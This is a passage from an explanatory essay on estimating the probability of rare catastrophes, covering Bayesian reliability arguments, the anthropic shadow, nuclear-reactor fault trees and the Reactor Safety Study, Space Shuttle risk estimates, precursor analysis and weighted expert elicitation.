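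The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe and needs 69 million miles without a fatality to reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. The safe car has a 99% chance of covering that distance without a fatality and the dangerous one has a 47% chance, so a clean record roughly doubles the odds. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles. One who starts with 50% needs about 273 million, almost the same as under the rule of three.

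The prior confidence therefore reduces the driving the company needs by about 200 million miles, but someone has to justify that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. No amount of driving will support a claim that the car is safer than its design goal, because the assessor has given no prior reason to believe it.

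Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the least favourable prior, and so what counts as "conservative", depends on the question. A prior that is cautious about the failure rate can be too optimistic about the chance of completing the next 1,000 trials without a failure.

Assuming that trials are independent can matter as much as the choice of prior. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. If successes tend to come in streaks, even poor software can run for a long time without failing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) includes cases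 where a cautious assessor should eventually become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate.

### 577 trials without a failure

In his 2012 slides on the military standard, Smith combined a clean record with the result of a simulation. An event occurred in 125 of 500,000 simulated runs, a rate of 0.00025. Separately, there had been 577 trials with no failures. Smith gave 0.0052 as the "probability of zero failures", but this is actually the 95% upper bound on the probability of a failure, 3/577. He then multiplied the two figures:

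0.00025 × 0.0052 = 0.0000013

He rated the result "remote", a level that covers everything from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

The product is an upper bound on the probability of an accident only if an accident requires both the simulated event and the kind of failure the trials tested for. The trials must also have reproduced the conditions the event creates, unless those conditions make no difference. Suppose the event is a fire and the trials tested a safety switch at room temperature. If the switch always fails in a fire, the probability of an accident is 0.00025, about 190 times higher than Smith's figure.

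The product also loses the 95% confidence level, because the simulated rate of 0.00025 is an estimate. If the rate were known exactly, multiplying it by a 95% upper bound would give another 95% upper bound. Smith could have used the rate's 95% upper bound, about 0.00029, but each of the two bounds could then be wrong 5% of the time, so the method would guarantee only 90% confidence in the product. Using a 97.5% bound for each factor restores the 95% guarantee and raises the result to about 0.0000019.

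This correction is easy and changes little, but it covers only random variation between simulation runs. If the event is ten times as common in reality as in the simulation, the accident estimate is too low by a factor of ten, and the confidence level does not account for that error. Smith himself listed the accuracy of simulations among the challenges of this approach.

None of these corrections would change the rating. The simulated rate of 0.00025 is "remote" on its own. Multiplying it by the second figure brought the result almost to the bottom of that level, and about 170 more clean trials would have made it "improbable".

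### When past trials stop counting

The rule of three assumes that p, the probability of an accident on each trial, stays constant. For the man in Los Angeles, the probability of being hurt when he opened his mailbox rose once there was a rattlesnake inside.

After a software update, an accident-free record may no longer count as evidence of safety. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, takes the strictest position, arguing that statistical evidence from miles already driven becomes invalid as soon as anyone changes the code. The reason, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and there is no limit to how much worse the new one might be. They add that the same program can be much less reliable for one user than for another, and that no one has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

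Zhao and colleagues calculated how far an assessor can rely on an earlier version's record when judging a new version. Suppose the first version of a car has driven the required 69 million miles without a fatality, and the company then releases a second version. If the assessor is certain that the second version is no more dangerous than the first, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the second version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

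The last figure is more than twice what the first version needed from scratch, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the first version met its design goal but believes only that the second is probably no worse than the first. The same calculation applies when the company moves an unchanged car to a new city. AI developers who replace their models every few months may face a similar problem, because much of their safety record may come from models they no longer use.

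One response is to expand gradually. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping". A company starts with limited use of its vehicles and increases it as safe miles accumulate, using conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each stage. This exposes fewer people while the evidence is weak, though it doesn't make the early evidence any stronger.

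### Survivors and the anthropic shadow

A record can also be free of catastrophes because nobody would have survived one to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could have wiped out humanity or its ancestors.

Suppose 1,000 planets like the Earth each have a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption during a certain period, and the intelligent species on each has a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have an eruption and 50 of their species survive, so 550 planets still have inhabitants. The inhabitants of only 50 of those 550 planets, or one in 11, find an eruption in their past. If they took one in 11 as the probability of an eruption, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5.

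If P is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability of surviving it, this factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, but if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, it is only 1.06. The effect therefore matters for extinction, but it makes little difference for a catastrophe that kills millions and that humanity is likely to survive.

Ćirković and colleagues applied the argument to hazards whose estimated frequency depends mainly on traces found on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Astronomers can partly avoid the problem by counting asteroids directly. Craters on the Moon are less helpful, because researchers cannot date many of them precisely and most of the large ones come from an unusually heavy bombardment about 4 billion years ago. To avoid the problem for cosmic catastrophes, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes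 inferring an upper limit on their frequency from how late humanity arose. If such catastrophes were very frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than humanity did.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts that people could never discover a past catastrophe that had wiped out all life, but denies that this biases estimates based on the historical record. Much of the wider debate is about whether survival is evidence of safety.

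Suppose the chance of an eruption is either 50% or 5%, and both seem equally plausible at first. The inhabitants of a planet then find that they exist and that there has been no eruption. The probability of this outcome is 50% if the chance of an eruption is 50%, and 95% if the chance is 5%, so it favours the lower chance by 1.9 to 1, just as an ordinary clean record would.

Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow treats the inhabitants' existence as given. Among inhabited planets, 91% have no past eruption if eruptions are common, and 99.5% have none if they are rare, so a clean record favours rare eruptions by only 1.09 to 1. But survival is 1.74 times as likely if eruptions are rare. Counting survival as evidence too raises the ratio to 1.9 to 1 (1.09 × 1.74) and removes the bias.

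One argument for counting a record of survival as evidence of safety comes from Russian roulette. Someone who has survived 20 rounds with the same revolver has good reason to think it was never loaded, even though they could not have observed their own death. Those who believe in an "anthropic shadow", which hides past risks from the observers who survived them, can reply that the player existed before the first round, whereas humanity exists only because its ancestors were lucky. With enough planets, there will be survivors somewhere whether catastrophic eruptions are common or rare. Whether being one of those survivors is evidence that eruptions are rare depends on disputed theories about how to reason from one's own existence.

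The roulette comparison fits better for dangers that are newer than humanity, such as nuclear war. People already existed when these dangers appeared, so their survival is easier to count as evidence, but the record is still short. If each year since 1945 counts as one trial with the same risk, the rule of three gives an upper bound of nearly 4% a year on the risk of nuclear war.

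## Building a probability from parts with fault trees and event trees

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), large American power reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without any fuel melting. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) By the rule of three, that record put an upper bound of about 1 in 67 per reactor-year on the probability of a melted core. That bound was too high to reassure people living near a plant, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 reactor-years without a melted core.

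Engineers can get further by breaking the accident into smaller events that happen often enough to count, such as a burst pipe or a pump that doesn't start. They then combine the probabilities of these events, as in the electric shock table. They call this method probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

### How the trees work

Analysts usually need both event trees and fault trees. An event tree maps what could happen after one starting event, while a fault tree traces one failure back to its possible causes.

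Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency cooling then has to start, or the core will melt. If the core melts, the containment building around the reactor either keeps the radioactive material in or lets it out. The event tree starts with the broken pipe and splits in two at emergency cooling and again at containment.

To find the probability that emergency cooling fails, the analyst draws a fault tree. Suppose the plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core. Both have to fail before cooling is lost, so the two failures meet at an "and" gate, where the analyst multiplies. But both pumps use the same power supply, and losing it would also stop the cooling. That failure joins the tree at an "or" gate, where the analyst adds. (Adding counts the cases in which both things happen twice, but this hardly matters when the probabilities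 are small.)

If each pump fails once in 100 attempts, the power supply fails once in 1,000, and the failures are independent, then:

P(cooling fails) ≈ 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011

Suppose also that the containment fails in one melt out of ten. The event tree then has three endings:

| After the pipe breaks | Outcome | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | No melt | About 1 in 1,000 reactor-years |
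| Cooling fails, containment holds | Melted core, little release | About 1 in 1 million |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | Melted core, large release | About 1 in 9 million |

The analyst now has a figure for a large release, even though no one has seen such a release. The fault tree also shows where the plant is weak. The power supply accounts for ten-elevenths of the cooling failures, so perfect pumps would reduce the risk by only 9%, while an independent second power supply would reduce it by about 90%. This comparison would still hold if pipes broke ten times as often as the analyst thought, because the frequency of broken pipes multiplies every path equally.

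### When one failure makes the next more likely

Suppose an accident requires four steps, and each has a probability of 0.1. If the steps are independent, the probability of the accident is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that each step after the first has a probability of 0.5 once the steps before it have occurred. The probability of the accident becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 80, which is 125 times as high.

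Someone who studied the steps separately could easily miss this. Each step might occur 10% of the time in ordinary conditions, so all four figures could come from good data. The mistake would be using the ordinary rate for a step that matters only after something else has gone wrong.

In a common cause failure, one event disables several parts. An earthquake can break a pipe and the pumps that should respond to it, and a technician who sets one valve wrongly may also set its backup wrongly. The shared power supply in the example was easy to include because it appears on the plant's drawings, but a repeated maintenance mistake does not, so analysts can miss it. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts quantifying AI risk also tend to overlook dependence between events in their published work.

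### The Reactor Safety Study

American officials tried to estimate the risk of reactor accidents before they had the tools to calculate it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, researchers estimated in 1957 that a sudden loss of coolant could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment also failed. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but it admitted that no one knew the exact figure or ever would.

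In 1972 the commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started a much larger study under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. About 60 people, plus consultants, worked on it for three years. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result, known as WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team examined two plants in detail, one of each main American type. They drew event trees for the ways in which a core might melt and fault trees for the safety systems. Failure rates for the parts came from reactors where possible and otherwise from similar equipment in other industries. Where there were no data, engineers used their judgement to estimate individual steps, but not the overall probability of a melted core.

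The team arrived at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, roughly 300 times lower than the bound from the accident-free record. They stated an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction (1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000). In the executive summary, they extended the results to 100 plants and compared them with other dangers. They estimated that fires, plane crashes and other non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people, and that a person living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

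### What the Lewis review found

The study drew heavy criticism, and in 1977 the regulator asked seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, considered the method sound and an important advance. They couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". They judged a factor of 5 too small but did not have time to work out a better figure.

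Their harshest criticism concerned a calculation about control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to enter. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail about once in a trillion attempts, but if one failure in 100 affects all the rods, they fail together about once in a million.

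The team treated these as lower and upper limits and took the geometric mean, the square root of their product:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues replied that the lower limit was absurd and that the team had no justification for placing its answer midway between the lower and upper limits on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the same limits would instead have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times the team's figure of 1 in a billion.

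Operating experience was a better check on the shutdown system as a whole. During a test at a German plant of American design, staff found the system out of order, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The system would therefore fail in about 6 emergencies out of 100,000, four to five times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study. For cases with so little data, the reviewers recommended stating bounds instead of a single number.

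Other problems also made the results look firmer than they were:

- The team applied its analysis of two plants to 98 others without estimating the extra uncertainty. Many of those plants lacked an automatic pump shut-off that, at the plant in the study, made a melt after a failed shutdown ten times less likely.
- The team was not always clear about which figures came from measurements, which from models and which from someone's judgement.
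- The team reported medians (middle values), which some readers mistook for averages. The team's standard curve, the log-normal, is skewed towards high values. If 90% of the values lie within a factor of 5 of the median, the average is 1.6 times the median. If the factor is 20, it is about five times the median. An analyst who understates the uncertainty will therefore also understate the average.

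In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

The regulator accepted the review in January 1979. Its policy statement appears in a letter from a staff lawyer, Lewis (1979), who shared the physicist's surname. The commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. They still supported wider use of PRA where the data were good enough. Staff searched for past decisions that relied on the study and found three uses that needed reconsideration.

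### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, though the containment kept most of the radioactive material inside.

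Rasmussen's team had identified all three elements of this accident as important contributors to risk: a disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down, a small coolant leak, and human error. In September 1978, six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in the agency's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident destroyed a reactor but saved the report. Official inquiries called for more use of PRA, and by 1982 the regulator considered it important for licensing and setting research priorities.

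The team had not predicted this accident in detail, and "human error" covers many possible accidents. But the finding still conflicted with the priorities of the time, when much of the reactor safety debate was about sudden breaks in the largest pipes. Someone who distrusted the figure of 1 in 20,000 could still have used the study to decide what to inspect.

The study had already led to one repair of this kind. At one of the two plants, the largest contributor to the risk of a melted core was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. By 1978 engineers had dealt with the problem at every reactor it affected.

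### Accidents missing from the tree

A ranking can include only the accidents someone has thought of. According to Lewis and colleagues, a real plant may have billions of possible paths to an accident, so analysts must choose which to study. The reviewers accepted that no list could be complete. The important question was whether the team had left out anything that would at least double the total risk.

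They disagreed about the answer. Nobody had found such a path in the three years since the study, but some reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience. The group as a whole was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the team claimed. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider classical PRA a poor fit for AI language models without major changes, because analysts may not even be able to list the main kinds of failure in advance.

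Sometimes analysts know a failure is possible and still give it a probability of zero. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, objects that risk studies of nuclear plants assume that the steel vessel around the core cannot fail. Yet the Yankee Rowe plant had to close because radiation had made its vessel brittle. The group also objects that the studies assume ageing does no damage and workers make far fewer mistakes than they do in practice. The group disputes the industry's claims, but its first criticism overlaps with the official review, in which Lewis and colleagues singled out vessel failure as a case where expert judgement could be badly wrong because nobody had any experience of it.

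Human action is difficult to include because people can make an accident better as well as worse. At Three Mile Island, operators mistakenly reduced the cooling. During a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, operators improvised ways to keep the core cool. Rasmussen's team could not quantify improvisation and left it out, which biased the estimated risk upward. This is one reason the reviewers couldn't say whether the total was too high or too low.

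Later analysts reported the uncertainty more openly. In a study of five plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission presented the frequency of core damage as a probability distribution. For accidents that begin inside the plant, rather than with an earthquake or other external event, the top of the 90% range was between 10 and 100 times the bottom. Such a range can include uncertainty about the failure rates in the tree, but it does not automatically allow for accidents that are missing from the tree.

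### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

The nuclear industry thought the reviewers had been too hard on the study's main estimate. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews for the power companies' research institute, concluded that the study's average risk was probably too high by a factor of 12 and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than 4. It also found the error bars 13 times too small, and so agreed with the Lewis Committee on that point.

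There is now much more experience to compare with the prediction. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000, that would lead to 0.7 melted cores on average. The observed number depends on what counts:

| What to count, worldwide to 2011 | Number | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
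| Separate accidents | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Separate accidents without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,300 |

Counting all five cores treats Fukushima as three independent failures, although one tsunami disabled all three reactors. Counting Fukushima as one failure avoids this but hides that a single event can destroy several reactors, which matters to anyone living near a large plant. Excluding Chernobyl is reasonable for judging the American study, which did not cover its Soviet design, but less so for estimating the danger of nuclear power in general. Including partial melting at small or experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate.

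All three rates are about 3 to 7 times the predicted 1 in 20,000. If the prediction was right, the chance of at least three accidents in this period was about 4%, and the chance of at least two was about 16%. The prediction was probably too low for the world as a whole, though by less than a factor of ten. The industry's claim that it was 12 times too high looks much less plausible, because even one accident would then have been unlikely.

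However, Rasmussen's team was predicting accidents only at American plants. The United States has had one such accident, at Three Mile Island, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. That is also above the predicted rate, but even if the prediction was exactly right, there was roughly a one in five chance of at least one accident. American plants also changed after 1979, partly because of lessons from the accident. The later record is therefore weaker evidence about the plants the team studied, and half a century of operation has tested the estimate only roughly.

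### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle provided a faster test, because its accidents were much more frequent. The shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated, and his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

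The estimates for the main engines alone were just as far apart. An independent engineer thought they would cause 1 or 2 failures per 100 missions. NASA engineers at the Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000 and NASA's management 1 in 100,000.

Feynman made a rough estimate of his own from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Engineers had fixed many of the faults, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise is at least 1 in 500 per engine per mission. A shuttle has three engines but can survive some failures, and he concluded that surprises alone gave a risk of at least 1 in 500 per mission. Faults that NASA already knew about added to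 that risk.

The solid-fuel boosters did have a base rate. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable if the early flights of new designs were left out. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and argued that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which seems to confuse the level of safety required with the level achieved.

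The shuttles flew 135 missions before they retired in 2011. Two shuttles were lost, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, which is one loss in about 68 flights. The chance of at least two losses was 39% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was right. One of the 270 boosters on these flights caused the loss of a shuttle, a rate within the range that Feynman considered possible.

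Even the engineers' figure was probably too low for the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts recalculated the risk of earlier missions using what they had learned about the shuttle's weaknesses. They estimated a risk of roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. At a constant risk of 1 in 10, the chance of completing the 24 missions before Challenger without a loss would have been 8%. The recalculated figure could therefore be somewhat too high, although those 24 missions don't prove it wrong. The analysts already knew which parts had failed, and it is easier to assign a high probability to a failure after seeing it.

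### An allowance for what the analysts missed

NASA later advised its analysts to add an allowance for "unknown and underappreciated" risk. Unknown risks are missing from the tree, while underappreciated ones are in it, or at least familiar to some engineers, but are judged less likely than they are. The rubber seals that failed on Challenger were an underappreciated risk, since engineers had seen hot gas damage such seals on earlier flights.

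Nobody can calculate this allowance from the tree, because it covers errors in the tree itself. NASA's analysts instead looked at earlier systems, including the shuttle and other launch vehicles. They compared the risk calculated at the start with the risk that later became apparent, and used the gap as a guide for new systems.

Suppose engineers calculated a risk of 1 in 100 for an earlier spacecraft's first flights, and later evidence raised the estimate to 1 in 25. Their calculation had found only a quarter of the risk. If the calculated risk for a similarly novel spacecraft is 1 in 400, the same fourfold correction would raise it to 1 in 100. The allowance for missed risk should be largest for a complex new design built under pressure, and should shrink as flights reveal its faults.

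The new spacecraft has no accident record, but risk analyses of earlier spacecraft have a record of being too optimistic, and that record provides the base rate for the allowance. It covers only a few programmes, and the ratios of later to earlier risk figures vary. The later figures are also often partly calculated rather than observed, as they were for the shuttle's early flights. Still, leaving out the allowance amounts to assuming that the analysts have missed nothing, which is hard to defend given the shuttle's history.

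### Turning near misses into evidence

A precursor is an event in which some, but not all, of the steps leading to an accident occur. Lewis and colleagues urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to analyse precursors as they occurred, using the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. The Commission has since run a programme that does this for American reactors.

The analyst sets the probability of everything that went wrong to 1 in the plant's trees. Anything that worked keeps its usual probability of failure, because it might have failed that day. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, given what went wrong.

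Suppose a pipe breaks at the plant in the earlier example and one emergency pump fails to start, but the other pump cools the core and nobody is hurt. The broken pipe and the failed pump now count as certain. The core would still have melted if the second pump had failed (0.01) or if the power had failed (0.001). The conditional probability of a meltdown is therefore about 0.011, or 1 in 90.

The method also works when a safety system fails but is not needed during the outage. Suppose inspectors discover that the emergency power supply has not worked for a month. The chance of a broken pipe in that month was about 1 in 12,000, and any break would have melted the core, so the conditional probability of a meltdown is also about 1 in 12,000. The regulator counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

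These figures help regulators decide which near misses to investigate first, and can provide a rough accident rate before there has been an accident. If ten precursors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an accident, occur in 500 reactor-years, they add up to 0.01 expected accidents, or 1 in 50,000 reactor-years. But the analyst must take the probabilities of the remaining steps from the same trees, so any dependence missing from the trees will also be missing from this rate.

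Rasmussen's team ran into this difficulty when it calculated how close the Browns Ferry fire had come to melting the core. The answer depended on how long certain valves would keep working and how quickly people could repair equipment. The team used a mathematical curve that allows any delay, however short. Lewis and colleagues considered this extremely dubious for repairs, which always take some minimum time.

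The damaged seals on the shuttle's boosters were precursors too, but NASA officials treated them as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one seal to a third of its radius. In a test, a seal failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice as high as it predicted.

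## Structured expert elicitation and how it is tested

NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of 1,000 in their estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. Analysts face the same problem whenever a fault tree contains a step with no failure data, because someone has to estimate the missing number. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining such judgements. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments" from experts about something uncertain in their own field, often in the form of probability distributions.

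### The steps of an elicitation

Suppose a government wants to know how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will raise the sea. The organisers first need a question with one right answer, such as how many centimetres the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100 if the world warms by 5°C. "Will the ice sheets collapse?" is too vague, because two glaciologists could agree about the ice but disagree about what counts as a collapse. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, suggest describing a measurement that is possible in principle but not in practice, and asking the experts to predict the result.

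The organisers then choose the experts. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends people who know the subject over people trained in probability and statistics. Panels are usually small. The 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 that Colson and Cooke (2017) collected in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* had between 4 and 21 experts each.

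Many experts have little practice in stating probabilities, so a facilitator trains them. In the World Health Organization study *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, facilitators spoke to each expert by Skype or phone and worked through a made-up example. Experts commonly give three numbers for each quantity. They should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the highest, which leaves a 90% chance that it lies between the lowest and highest.

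Each expert first answers in private, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person in the room. In many procedures the experts then compare their answers, explain their reasons and revise their figures. They may discover that two of them understood the question differently, or that one knows of a measurement the others have missed. Discussion doesn't necessarily make experts more confident. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays, found that working as a group made experts more consistent but less certain.

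Finally, the analyst combines the answers, which is easy to do badly. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, an equally narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead keeps substantial probability on both experts' ranges. According to Colson and Cooke, averaging the endpoints produced ranges that failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of their 33 studies.

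### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and SSHAC

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, usually without meeting. The rounds often continue until the answers settle. Experts who learn that they are outliers may well move towards the group, so closer agreement in later rounds doesn't prove that anyone knows more. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* objects that Delphi tries to eliminate uncertainty by forcing agreement, which is too strong, since experts remain free to keep their answers.

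The IDEA protocol (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") limits this pressure. Experts make private estimates, discuss them to clear up misunderstandings, and then estimate again in private. They don't have to agree, because the analyst averages the second estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this protocol to estimate risks from AI.

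SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private judgements, but the experts then discuss them and agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. Unlike averaging, this lets the experts give more weight to better arguments, but a persuasive speaker may also have more influence than the evidence justifies.

The SSHAC procedure is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which published it in 1997 after two large studies had reached very different conclusions about earthquakes at the same American nuclear sites. It separates two roles that experts tend to mix up: proponents, who argue for a particular model of earthquakes, and evaluators, who must weigh all the credible models. The evaluators try to represent the range of views that well-informed specialists could defend, and a separate panel reviews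 their process. The procedure has four levels, and the highest ones involve a series of workshops.

There is little evidence about which procedure works best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that empirical evidence to support a recommendation is lacking for almost every choice organisers face.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a procedure for testing experts before deciding how much to rely on them. Besides the target questions, the experts answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Cooke and colleagues describe a seed question from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention: of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016, how many contained Salmonella? The answer was 200. The 48 experts' middle estimates averaged 533,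 but the middle of their pooled distribution was close to 200.

The model gives each expert a calibration score and an information score, and *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* sets out both formulas. Each expert's three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, true values should fall in them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Write N for the number of seed questions and sᵢ for the share of true values that fell in bin i. The mismatch between the two is:

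T = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

An empty bin contributes zero. If the questions are independent and there are enough of them, T for a well-calibrated expert approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with three degrees of freedom because the four shares must add up to 1. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would show a mismatch at least as large as T. A score near zero means the expert's ranges are hard to reconcile with the answers.

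The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst chooses a background range that covers all the experts' numbers and the true value, with a margin at each end. If rᵢ is the fraction of the background range that bin i takes up, the score for the question is:

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

The analyst averages this over the seed questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the highest score on the seed questions.

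### Two experts and ten seed questions

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten questions, which the analyst has rescaled so that the background range is always 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that Anna always gives 20, 50 and 80, and Ben always gives 40, 50 and 60. The true values are 12, 25, 31, 43, 47, 52, 58, 66, 74 and 88.

| | True values in the four bins | T | Calibration | Information | Product |
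|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0.0021 |

Ben's information score, for example, is 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.4) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.1) = 1.15. His ranges are a third as wide as Anna's, so his information score is five times as high. But six of the ten answers fell outside his ranges, when only about one should have. Anna's calibration score is about 460 times his, so she gets 99% of the weight.

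Suppose two of the answers had been slightly different, 41 instead of 31 and 59 instead of 66. Anna's scores would not change. Ben would have four misses instead of six, his calibration score would rise to 0.10, and his weight would go from 1% to 38%.

This could greatly change the estimated probability of a catastrophe. If Anna puts it at 1 in 10,000 and Ben at 1 in 100, their weighted average is about 1 in 4,800 with the original answers and about 1 in 260 with the altered ones, even though their opinions about the catastrophe are the same. A simple average gives about 1 in 200.

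### Do the weights work on new questions?

In 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, weighting experts by performance did better on the seed questions than weighting them equally. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two problems with earlier comparisons of this kind: they tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, and they judged the results by the model's own scores.

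Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested how well the weights performed on questions that hadn't been used to calculate them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about 21% of the time.

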